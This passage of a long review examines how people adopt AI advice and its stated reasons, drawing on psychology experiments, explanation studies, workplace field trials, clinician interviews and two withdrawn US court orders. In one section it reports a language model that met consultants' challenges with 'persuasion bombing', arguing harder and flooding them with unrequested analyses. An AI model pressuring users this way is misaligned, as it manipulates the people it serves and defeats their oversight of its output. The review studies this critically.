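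In those two experiments, people who doubted the researchers also claimed slightly more often that a face had been swapped when it had not. Doubt seems to have made them more willing to report swaps rather than better at noticing them, and most swaps still went unreported. A doctor who has just watched an AI system crash may question its next few explanations more. A polished system that is usually right gives her little reason to do so, and the effect of a general warning that "AI can make mistakes" may fade quickly.

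### One's own argument under someone else's name

The participants in these studies took on positions that were not theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, did the reverse and presented people's own arguments to them as someone else's. In the first experiment, 237 online participants each solved five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and writing down why. They then saw every problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer supported by an argument, supposedly from another participant, and could keep their answer or change it.

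On the fourth problem, the reminder listed an answer the participant had not given as hers, and her real answer and argument appeared as the other person's.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed the switch, although only about a third of those could say which problem it had affected. Of the remaining 108 people, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so they had become both stricter and more discerning. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar results. In that experiment, 46% said they had noticed the switch, and the others rejected 58% of their own arguments, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers.

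The second experiment also measured how critically people judge their own arguments while writing them. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. They were much better at noticing mistakes in their arguments when these were presented as a stranger's than when they were writing them.

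Discover points out that the people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems, so the rest may not have been paying much attention. Inattention alone wouldn't make people reject more bad arguments than good ones, but the false reminder might have done so. People whose original answer was wrong now saw the right answer presented as their own, and they may have recognised it as right without finding a fault in the argument against it.

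The switch also changed two things at once, presenting the argument as someone else's and making it contradict what the reader took to be her own answer. Trouche and colleagues emphasise the disagreement, because people tend to examine an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an attempt to isolate the effect of the source, in which people judged equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted speakers. The source did not seem to affect their judgement. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's standing to influence how much effort people put into understanding the reasons, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. Similarly, Gaube and colleagues' radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, but followed it anyway.

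### Two opposite predictions for AI advice

A doctor who comes to feel that an AI's reason is her own will probably check it as leniently as people check arguments they have just written, and defending the diagnosis to a colleague may make her more committed to it. If she still recognizes the reason as the AI's, she may judge it more strictly than she would the same sentence in her own notes, and be better at telling a good reason from a bad one.

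How a doctor responds to the AI's reasons probably depends on whether she already has a view. If she has written down "heart failure", she reads the AI's case for pneumonia as an opponent's argument, like Trouche and colleagues' participants. If she sees "pneumonia" before she has looked at the film, she has no position to defend and may agree with the conclusion before she reaches the reason. This is another reason for doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

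But the medical students in Wuhan had committed to their answers before seeing the machine's explanations, and some still abandoned correct answers after reading them. The difference is probably that a logic problem contains everything a reader needs to find the flaw in an argument, and the students' drug questions did not. Disagreement gives people a motive to look for errors, but this is of little use if they can't recognise them.

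### How far the analogy goes

All of these experiments depend on deception about what people chose or wrote, whereas a hospital system normally labels its advice. A doctor knows where a labelled explanation came from when she reads it, but the label can get lost later. A junior doctor who pastes the system's sentence into the notes will find it there the next morning under her own name, much as the Swedish voters found someone else's marks on their answer sheets. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave US voters false feedback on their survey answers, suggests that people interpret their own responses and infer the reasons behind them. A doctor rereading her notes might do the same, but none of these studies tested that.

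Most of the tasks also concerned taste or opinion, so someone who came to support a petrol tax had not made a factual error. Whether the man with the cough has pneumonia is a question of fact, and the doctor can look at his X-ray again. Only the logic problems had right answers, and people did catch many of the bad arguments in those.

The largest gap in these experiments is that none of them led people to take a stranger's reason for their own. Trouche and colleagues did the reverse, passing off people's own reasons as a stranger's. In the choice-blindness studies, the researchers planted only a choice and people made up the reasons themselves, whereas an AI system supplies both. Evidence that people adopt an AI's reasons as their own has to come from what they say and write after using it, including how often they repeat its wording.

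## Experiments that measure responsibility and the reasons people give after AI advice

Researchers usually count how often people accept AI advice, and few have asked people who was responsible for the decision or why they took the advice. Those few recruited mostly crowdworkers and students, and they measured different kinds of ownership.

### Giving the AI the credit

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After answering, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. For 102 of them, the AI's answer came with SHAP scores for a few features of the car. The AI was 98% accurate on ordinary listings, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was right only half the time. Participants weren't told during the task whether any answer was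 correct.

Participants lost more right answers than they gained by following this AI's advice. On average over the 12 cars, they switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once, and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times. More than half never switched from right to wrong, so the findings about those switches depend on fewer than 100 people.

After the last car, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. One of the responsibility statements was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation". These responsibility ratings measure the second sense of ownership, feeling responsible, only indirectly, through how much responsibility people assign to the AI. The average was 3.3 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, so participants on average leaned slightly against holding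 the AI responsible.

Matschak and colleagues then estimated how the ratings related to bad switches. A positive number in the table means people who found the AI's reasoning clearer made more bad switches.

| Route from "the AI's reasoning was clear" to bad switches | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through responsibility given to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
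| Total | +0.173 |

The direct route compares people who trusted the AI equally and gave it equal responsibility. Those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer bad switches, perhaps because they could see where it went wrong. But people who found the reasoning clearer usually also trusted the AI more and gave it more of the responsibility, and those who did made more bad switches. Statisticians call this *competing mediation* because the routes have opposite effects, and here the harmful routes through trust and responsibility were stronger.

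Matschak and colleagues explain the responsibility route by citing a review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that people think more carefully when they expect to have to justify a judgement. Someone who attributes the result to the AI has less reason to check it.

The total association between clarity and switching was almost the same for right advice (0.174) as for wrong advice (0.173). These totals don't support the researchers' further claim that explanations made people follow wrong advice without a comparable effect for right advice. Participants who found the AI clear seem to have followed it more in general, much as lay people did in several of the earlier experiments.

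### What the ratings can prove

The researchers randomized only whether participants saw the SHAP scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the scores made the AI seem clearer, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the causal chain, because the researchers did not randomize participants' trust in the AI or their sense of responsibility.

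Judging by the paper's correlations, participants who saw SHAP scores made about 0.3 more bad switches each than those who did not, and gave the AI about 0.3 points more responsibility. In a sample of 200, chance could easily produce either difference. The experiment therefore does not show that SHAP scores reduced bad switches or moved responsibility to the AI. Both claims depend on participants' ratings of how clear the AI was.

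Participants also rated the AI after they had finished, so their switches may have influenced their ratings. Someone who had changed three answers to match the AI could truthfully say that the outcome was largely due to it. She may also have judged the AI competent to make sense of having followed it, a little like people in choice-blindness experiments who gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected. People who know little about cars might also both switch more and credit the AI more. Matschak and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives, but neither allowed the switches to influence the ratings.

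A better test would vary responsibility itself. One proposed safeguard is a reminder such as "Final decision authority remains with you." If researchers showed it to a random half of participants, and that half made fewer bad switches than the rest, the case that responsibility affects these switches would be much stronger.

If the route is real, it is a different failure from adopting the machine's reasons. A doctor who adopts the AI's reason believes she diagnosed pneumonia because of air-filled bronchi, while a doctor who hands over responsibility thinks of pneumonia as the system's diagnosis and may never form a view about the bronchi. Both accept the same wrong advice. Some doctors might do both, writing the reason in the notes as their own and blaming the system when the patient gets worse. Matschak and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons, so the study can't show how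 often either happens.

### Managers reviewing an AI colleague's work

Managers may also hand over responsibility when their employer presents an AI as a member of staff. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which managers and executives had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told some that an unnamed AI tool had created the documents, others that it was a human team member named Alex, and the rest that it was an AI team member named Alex-3. The 813 reliable responses showed no significant differences overall, but there was a big difference among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees".

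*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger figures for what appears to be the same experiment. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, individual accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability managers attributed to the AI rose by 8 points. Kropp and colleagues work at the research institute of BCG, a consulting firm. If the effect comes mainly from firms that already have AI employees, the figures are weak evidence about managers in general.

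This is the only experiment here with a professional sample, but the documents came without explanations. It measured managers' opinions about who is accountable, which is ownership in the third sense, answering to others.

### Reasons written on demand

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, came closer to measuring the first sense of ownership, holding the reasons for a decision. Students in a data science course at a US university wrote a short data analysis proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each one. The researchers designed four suggestions to be sound and four to be flawed. Of the flawed suggestions, one offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended an irrelevant data source, one misinterpreted what the results might mean, and one moved the student's main hypothesis behind a long stretch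 of background.

One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions widened from 16 percentage points to 45. Few of the experiments described so far improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad so clearly. Making students decide on each suggestion separately did little by itself. In another group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to go through the suggestions one by one, 31% accepted them all.

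Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, those who had to give reasons took a median of about five minutes over their decisions, compared with two minutes for the other group. The extra time may have helped as much as the reasons did. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although suspicion alone should have made them reject more of the sound ones. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the acceptance rates.

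Students gave poor reasons for accepting flawed suggestions. Most often they endorsed the suggestion with phrases such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a rule of thumb, for example that extra evidence is always good, to a theory the AI had made up. Some repeated the AI's justification. In particular, students who accepted the badly placed hypothesis wrote that the change would improve flow, readability or structure, the same benefits the AI had cited.

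That repetition looks like adoption, but a student who wanted to finish the task could have satisfied the requirement by rewording a suggestion that had just appeared on the screen. Tao and colleagues don't say how many students repeated the AI's case, and one researcher, who knew which suggestions were flawed, coded most of the answers. Nobody asked the students later, without the suggestions in front of them, whether they still believed what they had written. The students gave reasons, so they met one part of the first sense, but the study did not test whether they believed those reasons or would drop them if they turned out false.

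Students who made the right decision didn't always have a good reason for it either. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 24 said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other objection. Only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. A student who rejects a fabricated theory because it supports the other side will presumably accept one that supports her own. If a hospital asked doctors to justify accepting or rejecting AI advice, it might likewise see fewer errors in their decisions but learn little from their justifications about what they had checked.

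### Control over the words

Tao and colleagues cite earlier work on AI-assisted writing that measured ownership more directly. Draxler and colleagues report that people who accept substantial contributions from an AI feel less ownership of the text, though according to the paper's title they still declare themselves the authors. Lee and colleagues found that how much of the writing remains the writer's own depends on when suggestions appear and what the writer has to do to accept them. People therefore seem to feel more ownership when they have more control over the process. If that holds outside writing, requiring doctors to type their own justification might make them feel more responsible for a diagnosis, even when the reason they type is the AI's.

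A writer can feel little ownership of a text and still take on its opinions. Tao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted the views they expressed towards the model's. This experiment comes about as close as any of these studies to showing people adopting a machine's position, but it concerns opinions, which a writer cannot check against anything the way a doctor can check a diagnosis against an X-ray.

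### Setting aside what only the person knows

When people adopt an AI's reasons, those reasons may displace ones they already had. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* with 752 online participants who played hiring managers. For each candidate, participants decided whether to hire, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

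In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had ratings of the candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so. Each point for fit counted for 1.5 in the formula that produced the right answers, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education. A participant therefore had good reason to overrule the AI when a candidate looked strong on paper but scored 1 for fit.

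One group saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. A second group also saw brief reasoning, a single line of argument leading to the recommendation. A third saw extensive reasoning, three lines of argument that all led to it.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
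| Final decision agreed with AI, person had the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants in all three groups followed the AI less once they had information it lacked, but the drop was smaller among those who could see its reasoning. Their accuracy also improved less. The reasoning influenced them even though they had already made their own decision in each round, as it did with the medical students in Wuhan.

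Three lines of argument were no more persuasive than one. This surprised the researchers, because psychologists have generally found longer arguments more persuasive. The result fits the competence-signal account, in which the presence of a reason matters more than its content. But the brief version already contained a complete argument, so the experiment doesn't show that just any reason would have worked.

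"Crowds out" is a strong description of these results. Participants who saw reasoning still got 82% to 89% of the benefit that the extra rating gave to people who saw no reasoning. Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning made decisions slightly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was sensible. A group that starts higher has less room to gain, so part of the shortfall may come from better early decisions rather than later neglect of the personality rating. The agreement figures are better evidence of neglect, since participants who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four points more often even though they knew what it was missing.

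Chen and colleagues measured behaviour and did not ask participants how far the decisions felt like their own, but the experiment bears on the first sense of ownership because participants had a reason of their own and gave it less weight. Suppose the doctor in the emergency department learns from the man with the cough that he sleeps propped up on pillows because he can't breathe lying flat. That points to his heart, and a system that receives only the X-ray and temperature doesn't have this information. She would lose the best reason anyone had if a fluent paragraph about the right lung made her set this aside. The researchers think experts might trust their own knowledge more than the participants did, or might find reasoning in their field's jargon especially convincing.

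### When people would rather not see the reason

An explanation can also contain information that a person would prefer not to know. The loan experiment that Altiorem summarised comes from *Preference for Explainable AI*, a 2026 working paper by Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School. Online participants decided on real $10,000 loans for two borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated low risk and the other high risk. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid.

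*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. Participants whose pay depended on repayment avoided the explanation more often than the others, but that difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. The study's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), proposed telling participants whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even.

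The extra avoidance thus appeared when people stood to profit from the advice and the reason for it might be discriminatory. Altiorem reports that when explanations showed race and gender adding to a borrower's risk, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards an equal split of the loans, against the AI's most profitable recommendation. Anyone who didn't look at the explanation could follow that recommendation without having to think of it as unfair.

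This complicates Lerner and Tetlock's finding that having to justify a decision makes people more careful. An explanation helps someone who has to answer for a decision only if she could repeat it aloud. A lender can write "low income" in a loan file, but not "female borrower". If she expects a reason she can't write down, she may serve her own interests better by not asking. But not asking gave decision makers little protection from the participants who could cut their pay. Under Chan's plan, each dollar cut cost those participants one cent. The pay-cutting part of the experiment is the only one in this group to measure the third sense of ownership in behaviour, although the decision makers were answering to strangers for a few dollars.

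In a second experiment, Chan removed fairness concerns. An AI labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. They then learned privately that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was wrong if the gap had caused it. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenter walked them through the logic, and then by 23.7%.

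Chan's participants didn't realize that an explanation could help them use their own knowledge, while Chen and colleagues' participants used their knowledge less after seeing one. Chan's explanation would have shown participants which fact the AI's rating was based on, so that anyone who knew better could discount it. The reasoning in the hiring experiment was an argument for a recommendation, based on ratings that participants could already see. For the doctor with the coughing man, a note that the system had no information about his breathing at night would be more useful than three good arguments for pneumonia. Chan's participants were not lenders, and loan officers, who deal with gaps in employment every week, might have seen the value of the explanation without the lesson.

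## Evidence from workplaces: field trials, interviews and signed documents

Most of the participants described so far made decisions that affected nobody. Professionals at work know their field, make decisions that affect real people and may have to explain them later. Any of these differences could change how they use an AI's reasons. Researchers have run few randomized experiments under such conditions. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews, observation and occasional public failures.

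### A reason the counsellors disagreed with

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a public employment service in the European Union from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registers there as unemployed, a counsellor assesses their risk of being out of work for a year or more. The researchers gave counsellors a model that estimated this risk as a probability and rated it low, medium or high. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it, and they recorded their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. In December 2021 the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

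The researchers randomized job centres, not individual counsellors. In three centres, 77 counsellors saw only the probability and the rating. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw SHAP scores for six features of the candidate. When the rating was high, these were the six features that had raised the probability most.

Wan and colleagues expected SHAP scores to cause trouble when a displayed feature clashed with what counsellors believed. To find such a feature, they looked at the centres without SHAP scores and worked out which features drove the model's predictions and which led counsellors to change them. College education fit, because the model tended to rate graduates as higher risk and counsellors tended to lower those ratings. Nobody asked the counsellors what they thought about graduates, so the belief is inferred from their decisions as a group.

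The main analysis covers 5,728 candidates whom the model rated high risk. When college education was not on the list of six features, counsellors who saw SHAP scores were right 3.5 percentage points less often than counsellors who did not see them. When it was on the list, the gap widened by 10.4 points, to about 14. The researchers compared these candidates with candidates at the other centres whose lists would have included college education, which makes the comparison fair in that important respect.

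The table gives the effect of SHAP scores for candidates with college education on the list, calculated from the paper's regressions.

| What the counsellor did with the high-risk rating | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it | −7 | +0.17 |
| Changed it | −19 | −0.06 |

Most of the damage occurred when counsellors overrode the model. Without SHAP scores, the ratings they changed turned out right less often than the ones they kept. The gap was about 43 percentage points for most candidates but only 16 for those whose SHAP list would have included college education, so the counsellors' instinct about graduates had some merit. When counsellors saw the scores, the gap for the second group grew to about 27 points.

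Wan and colleagues think the scores drew counsellors' attention to the feature they disagreed with and away from others. For example, a counsellor might see both age and a degree listed beside a 58-year-old unemployed engineer's high rating. Thinking it absurd that a degree should make him harder to place, the counsellor might lower the rating and overlook his age, which was one of the stronger influences on the model. This explanation is plausible, but the table can't prove it, because counsellors chose which ratings to change and the scores may have altered that choice. The two groups may therefore have overridden the model for different kinds of candidate.

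The result is also less certain than one would expect from 5,728 cases. The paper's margins of error are about the size they would be if all the cases were independent, but the researchers assigned only six centres. Six centres can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if the scores had no effect, the most extreme possible result would turn up in one division out of 20, or two out of 20 counting results in either direction. The trial also overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably changed who stayed unemployed.

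These counsellors did not adopt the machine's reason and seem to have disagreed with it, but it still made their decisions worse. When they kept the model's rating despite the disagreement, they were more confident in it but no more accurate, which is a problem for someone who has to defend the rating. They also never learned which of their assessments had been wrong, so they could not find out whether they or the model understood graduates better.

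### Reasons for rejecting an idea

Reasons that people find agreeable, or can't check, seem to work differently. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied screening at MIT Solve, a platform that funds ventures with a social purpose. The screeners, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community, decided whether each of 48 real submissions to a 2024 challenge on health equity should go on to the next stage. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and named the criteria that a failing one had missed. The researchers randomly varied whether screeners had no AI help, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale (a "narrative").

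Either kind of AI help made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. The narratives made no significant difference when GPT-4's objection concerned an objective criterion, one that depends on measurable facts. When the criterion was subjective, screeners followed its advice 12 points more often if they had a narrative.

This fits the explanation that screeners defer when advice is hard to check better than the explanation that they take narratives as a sign of competence. If narratives had only made GPT-4 look capable, they should have raised compliance on both factual and subjective criteria. A screener can check a fact against the submission, but she has only her own opinion to weigh against a confident paragraph about whether an idea is original enough.

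Experts responded much as the volunteers did. But Lane and colleagues defined experts as MIT Solve's employees, reviewers and financial sponsors, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether knowledge of global health would protect anyone.

The researchers also tracked mouse clicks. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on its advice overrode it more often, especially if they were given a narrative. Looking more closely may have made them more critical, but Lane and colleagues note that people who already disagreed may have been gathering material to justify their decision. The click data can't show which explanation is right.

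*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, analyses 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejection. They followed narratives more when these were persuasive and when the AI's assessments agreed across criteria. Similarly, car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment took agreement between an AI's separate verdicts as confirmation. The screeners' extra compliance did not lead to better decisions than recommendations without narratives did.

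The versions differ on whether screeners given narratives did better than screeners with no AI. In the 2025 conference paper, both AI groups did better than unaided screeners. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the latest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but narratives did not, because narratives led screeners to reject more ideas that should have passed. The more reliable finding is that narratives increased compliance without improving decision quality, since it appears in both versions.

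"Should have passed" here means that an independent expert panel would have let the idea through. That standard is reasonable, but it is a judgment rather than an objective fact, and panels can also miss unusual ideas. A wrong rejection does more damage at this stage than a wrong pass, because only ideas that pass are reviewed again at the next stage.

Wright quotes the researchers as saying that narratives replace independent checking with persuasive text. They may be right, but decisions and clicks can't show whether screeners adopted the narratives' reasons as their own.

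### When the model argues back

Wan and colleagues concluded from the job centres that showing people a model's reasons is not enough. They want people and the model to be able to negotiate, exchanging arguments and evidence until it becomes clear which of them has made the mistake. Unlike a SHAP score, a chatbot can respond to a counsellor who thinks its reasons are absurd.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader* studied 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a large language model to recommend strategic decisions for a business. According to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, when consultants challenged the model's analysis, it argued harder instead of reconsidering, using appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. The researchers call this *persuasion bombing*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model flooded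 consultants with data and analyses they had not requested.

A consultant who asks a colleague "are you sure?" learns something from the answer, because the colleague may hesitate or recheck the figures. If the model produces a longer case whether or not it is right, she learns very little from asking it. Khanna and colleagues' formula for the students in Wuhan shows how this could mislead her. Suppose she thinks the model's recommendation is as likely to be right as wrong, and each new argument doubles the odds in her mind. After one reply she is 67% sure, after two 80%, and after three 89%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real concern, which is that she would count three replies as three pieces of evidence when they all come from the same model working with the same information.

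A reply aimed at the reader's own doubt may be more effective than a longer opening argument. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that three lines of argument persuaded people no more than one, but their participants saw all three at once and had raised no objection.

Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick, one of the study's researchers, told MIT Sloan that this compromises the whole idea of having a human check the AI's output. That goes too far. The harm depends on how often consultants gave in when the model was wrong, and a model that keeps its answer when it is right is doing what Wan and colleagues asked for. Models also differ in how readily they change their answers when challenged, and developers can alter this through training. Still, many organisations rely on professionals to catch errors by questioning the AI, and that works only if the model's responses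 depend on whether it was right.

### Finding a reason for someone else

Many professionals want an AI to explain its output because others will ask them to explain their decisions. Ferreira and Monteiro (2021), in *The human-AI relationship in decision-making*, argue that designers should build explanations around this need. They studied business experts who use an AI's output for part of a decision and then have to justify the whole decision to peers and superiors. In their view, if an AI influenced the decision, the justification may have to include how the AI reached its output.

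CheXplain is a prototype that Xie and colleagues designed for physicians who are not radiologists. The physician types in a question about a chest X-ray, much as she would ask a radiologist. The system marks regions of the image, labels them normal, abnormal or relevant to her question, and shows contrasting X-rays from other patients. Xie and colleagues distinguish between explanations, which describe how the system processed the image, and justifications, which bring in outside information such as how common a disease is or what a similar X-ray looked like. Physicians often wanted justifications. A doctor treating a patient with a cough may find a similar X-ray from another patient more useful than a heatmap that shows exactly which parts of the image the system relied on.

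Ferreira and Monteiro describe how a physician arrives with a hypothesis, puts it to the system as a question, and can use the result in her justification if it confirms the hypothesis. They present this as a benefit, but people check least in this situation because the reason supports what they already believe. For example, a physician who asks only about pneumonia gets material for a note about pneumonia. Their paper sets out a position without testing it, so it doesn't show whether physicians would use such a system to examine their hypothesis or only to justify it. Ferreira and Monteiro ask whether explaining is enough to make people aware of how far an AI has influenced them, but leave the question open.

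Some AI tools now act without waiting for a professional's approval, so the professional has to explain to a client a decision she did not make. Researchers who compared workplaces with such tools found that professionals differed in whether they relied on their own expertise or on AI techniques to do this, and in how closely they engaged with the tool. The findings were preliminary and do not show how common each practice is.

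If an insurer's tool refuses a claim for water damage, the claims adviser might tell the client that the leak had built up slowly, which his policy excludes. She may be right about the leak and the policy, but unless she has looked into how the tool reached its decision, she doesn't know whether that was why it refused the claim. She is rather like the people in Johansson and colleagues' experiment who gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, except that she knows she didn't make the choice. The client, unaware that the tool made it, will appeal against the reason she gave him, though the tool may have refused the claim for a different one.

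In that case the professional supplies the reason for the machine's decision. Radiologists at a large US hospital had a similar problem at an earlier stage, when they had to decide using an AI's result that came without a reason. Lebovitz and colleagues (2022) observed three departments there, where radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools often disagreed with the radiologist's first reading and gave no explanation. Wan and colleagues cite this study as evidence that an opaque AI can reduce doctors' trust by making them less certain.

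Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently worked the AI's results into their final judgement. They questioned the results by going back to the images and relating the AI's claims to what they knew. In the other two departments, radiologists mostly went with their own reading, so the AI contributed little to their reports even though it was officially part of the process.

The tools gave no reasons for their results, so neither group could adopt the machine's reasons. The radiologists who interrogated the results had to find a reason on the film before they could change their minds, and they can defend a reason found that way. A fluent explanation might have let them skip that search. The study can't show whether that would have been better or worse, because all the tools were opaque and the departments also differed in their tasks and working habits.

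### Evidence before explanations

*Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports interviews with 59 intensive-care professionals from 24 countries, including 41 physicians and 11 nurses. Most said they could do without explanations from AI. They were not worried about systems whose workings they couldn't see, and thought it far more important to have evidence that a system was safe and helped patients.

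Several clinicians compared AI with equipment they already trust. One physician said they did not really understand how a dialysis machine works, but its safety record reassured them. An anaesthetist pointed out that the monitors that measure depth of anaesthesia run on patented algorithms, so doctors "just get a number". He wanted to know when the number might be wrong.

The comparison with a thermometer holds only in part. A doctor can act on a fever without understanding how the thermometer works, but the reading is one fact she weighs with others, whereas a system that outputs "pneumonia" has already combined the facts into a diagnosis. A good safety record gives her a reason to trust the system in general, but it doesn't explain why this patient has pneumonia, which the consultant will ask her in the morning.

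A minority thought explanations essential, and their reasons had much to do with answering to others. One physician wanted to know the reasons for the machine's answer, partly for medico-legal purposes. A nurse said that since she always had to be able to explain her decisions, the computer probably should too.

Most interviewees saw no great problem about responsibility as long as AI remained one tool among many, since the clinician would still be responsible. They were much less sure who would be responsible if a system changed a patient's treatment by itself. Answering for a decision is the third sense of ownership, and the interviewees seem to have assumed that it stays with the clinician when the reasons come from AI.

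The interviews give reason to doubt how much that responsibility involves. In some of the most digitalised units, monitors record patients' vital signs automatically, and regulations require staff to verify the data at regular intervals. Participants said that staff often confirmed large amounts of data without checking it in detail, even though they were formally responsible for it. No AI was involved, but a hospital that asks the same staff to confirm an AI's reasons several times an hour should expect much the same.

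The interviews show a range of clinicians' views but can't show how common each view is. McLennan and colleagues chose people to cover different regions and backgrounds and found others through earlier interviewees, so "most" means most of these 59 people. The great majority were not using AI at work. The interviews took place between December 2021 and August 2022, before ChatGPT, when an AI in intensive care usually meant a risk score. A doctor who is indifferent to how a risk score works might feel differently about a system that offers to write her notes.

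Interviews are also weak evidence about adoption, because a clinician who has come to think of a machine's reason as her own will sincerely describe it as her clinical judgement.

### Two court orders

Signed documents avoid some of these difficulties because they record what a professional put her name to. Judges' orders are a particularly clear case, because judges have to give reasons, the reasons are public, and the losing side's lawyers have a strong motive to check them.

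In the summer of 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and attributed quotations to them that they did not contain. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

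Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI had played a part. In letters he released in October 2025, they said it had. In Neals's chambers, a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure. In Wingate's, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents in the court's file. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before the usual review, and both described new checks to stop it happening again.

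The person who had worked with the AI did not sign anything. The judges answered for the orders, withdrawing them and explaining themselves to a senator. But they can hardly have held the reasons in the sense of believing them and being able to defend them, because some of the reasons referred to things that did not exist and the drafts had skipped the stage at which the judges would normally have examined them.

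Wingate's replacement order reached the same result as the first. He may well have had sound reasons for blocking the law all along. If so, he made the decision himself, but the people bound by the first order had been reading a justification that had little to do with his reasons.

Not all of this is due to AI. Clerks were drafting opinions for judges to sign long before language models existed. The difference is that a judge can ask a clerk why she cited a case and expect her to have read it. Neither order involved an AI explanation in the strict sense. The tools produced material for the reasons, and staff passed it on, but nobody has suggested that the tools recommended a ruling and gave reasons for it.

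We can't estimate from two cases how often this happens. They became public because anyone with access to the case law and the court file could find the errors. Nobody would have complained about an order with real citations whose central argument a clerk had copied from a chatbot without thinking it through. Courts may have issued many such orders or hardly any, and we can't find out by counting the ones that lawyers catch.

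## Arguments over whether a borrowed reason can be the professional's own

The withdrawn court orders were easy to condemn because some of their reasons were false. A true reason that came from a machine is harder to judge. Suppose the AI's text on the man with the cough reads "right lower lobe opacity, consistent with pneumonia", where an opacity is an area that looks whiter than it should on an X-ray. The opacity is there, but the junior doctor writes it in the notes because the AI's text mentioned it. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether that reason can count as hers.

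### What the doctor did with the phrase

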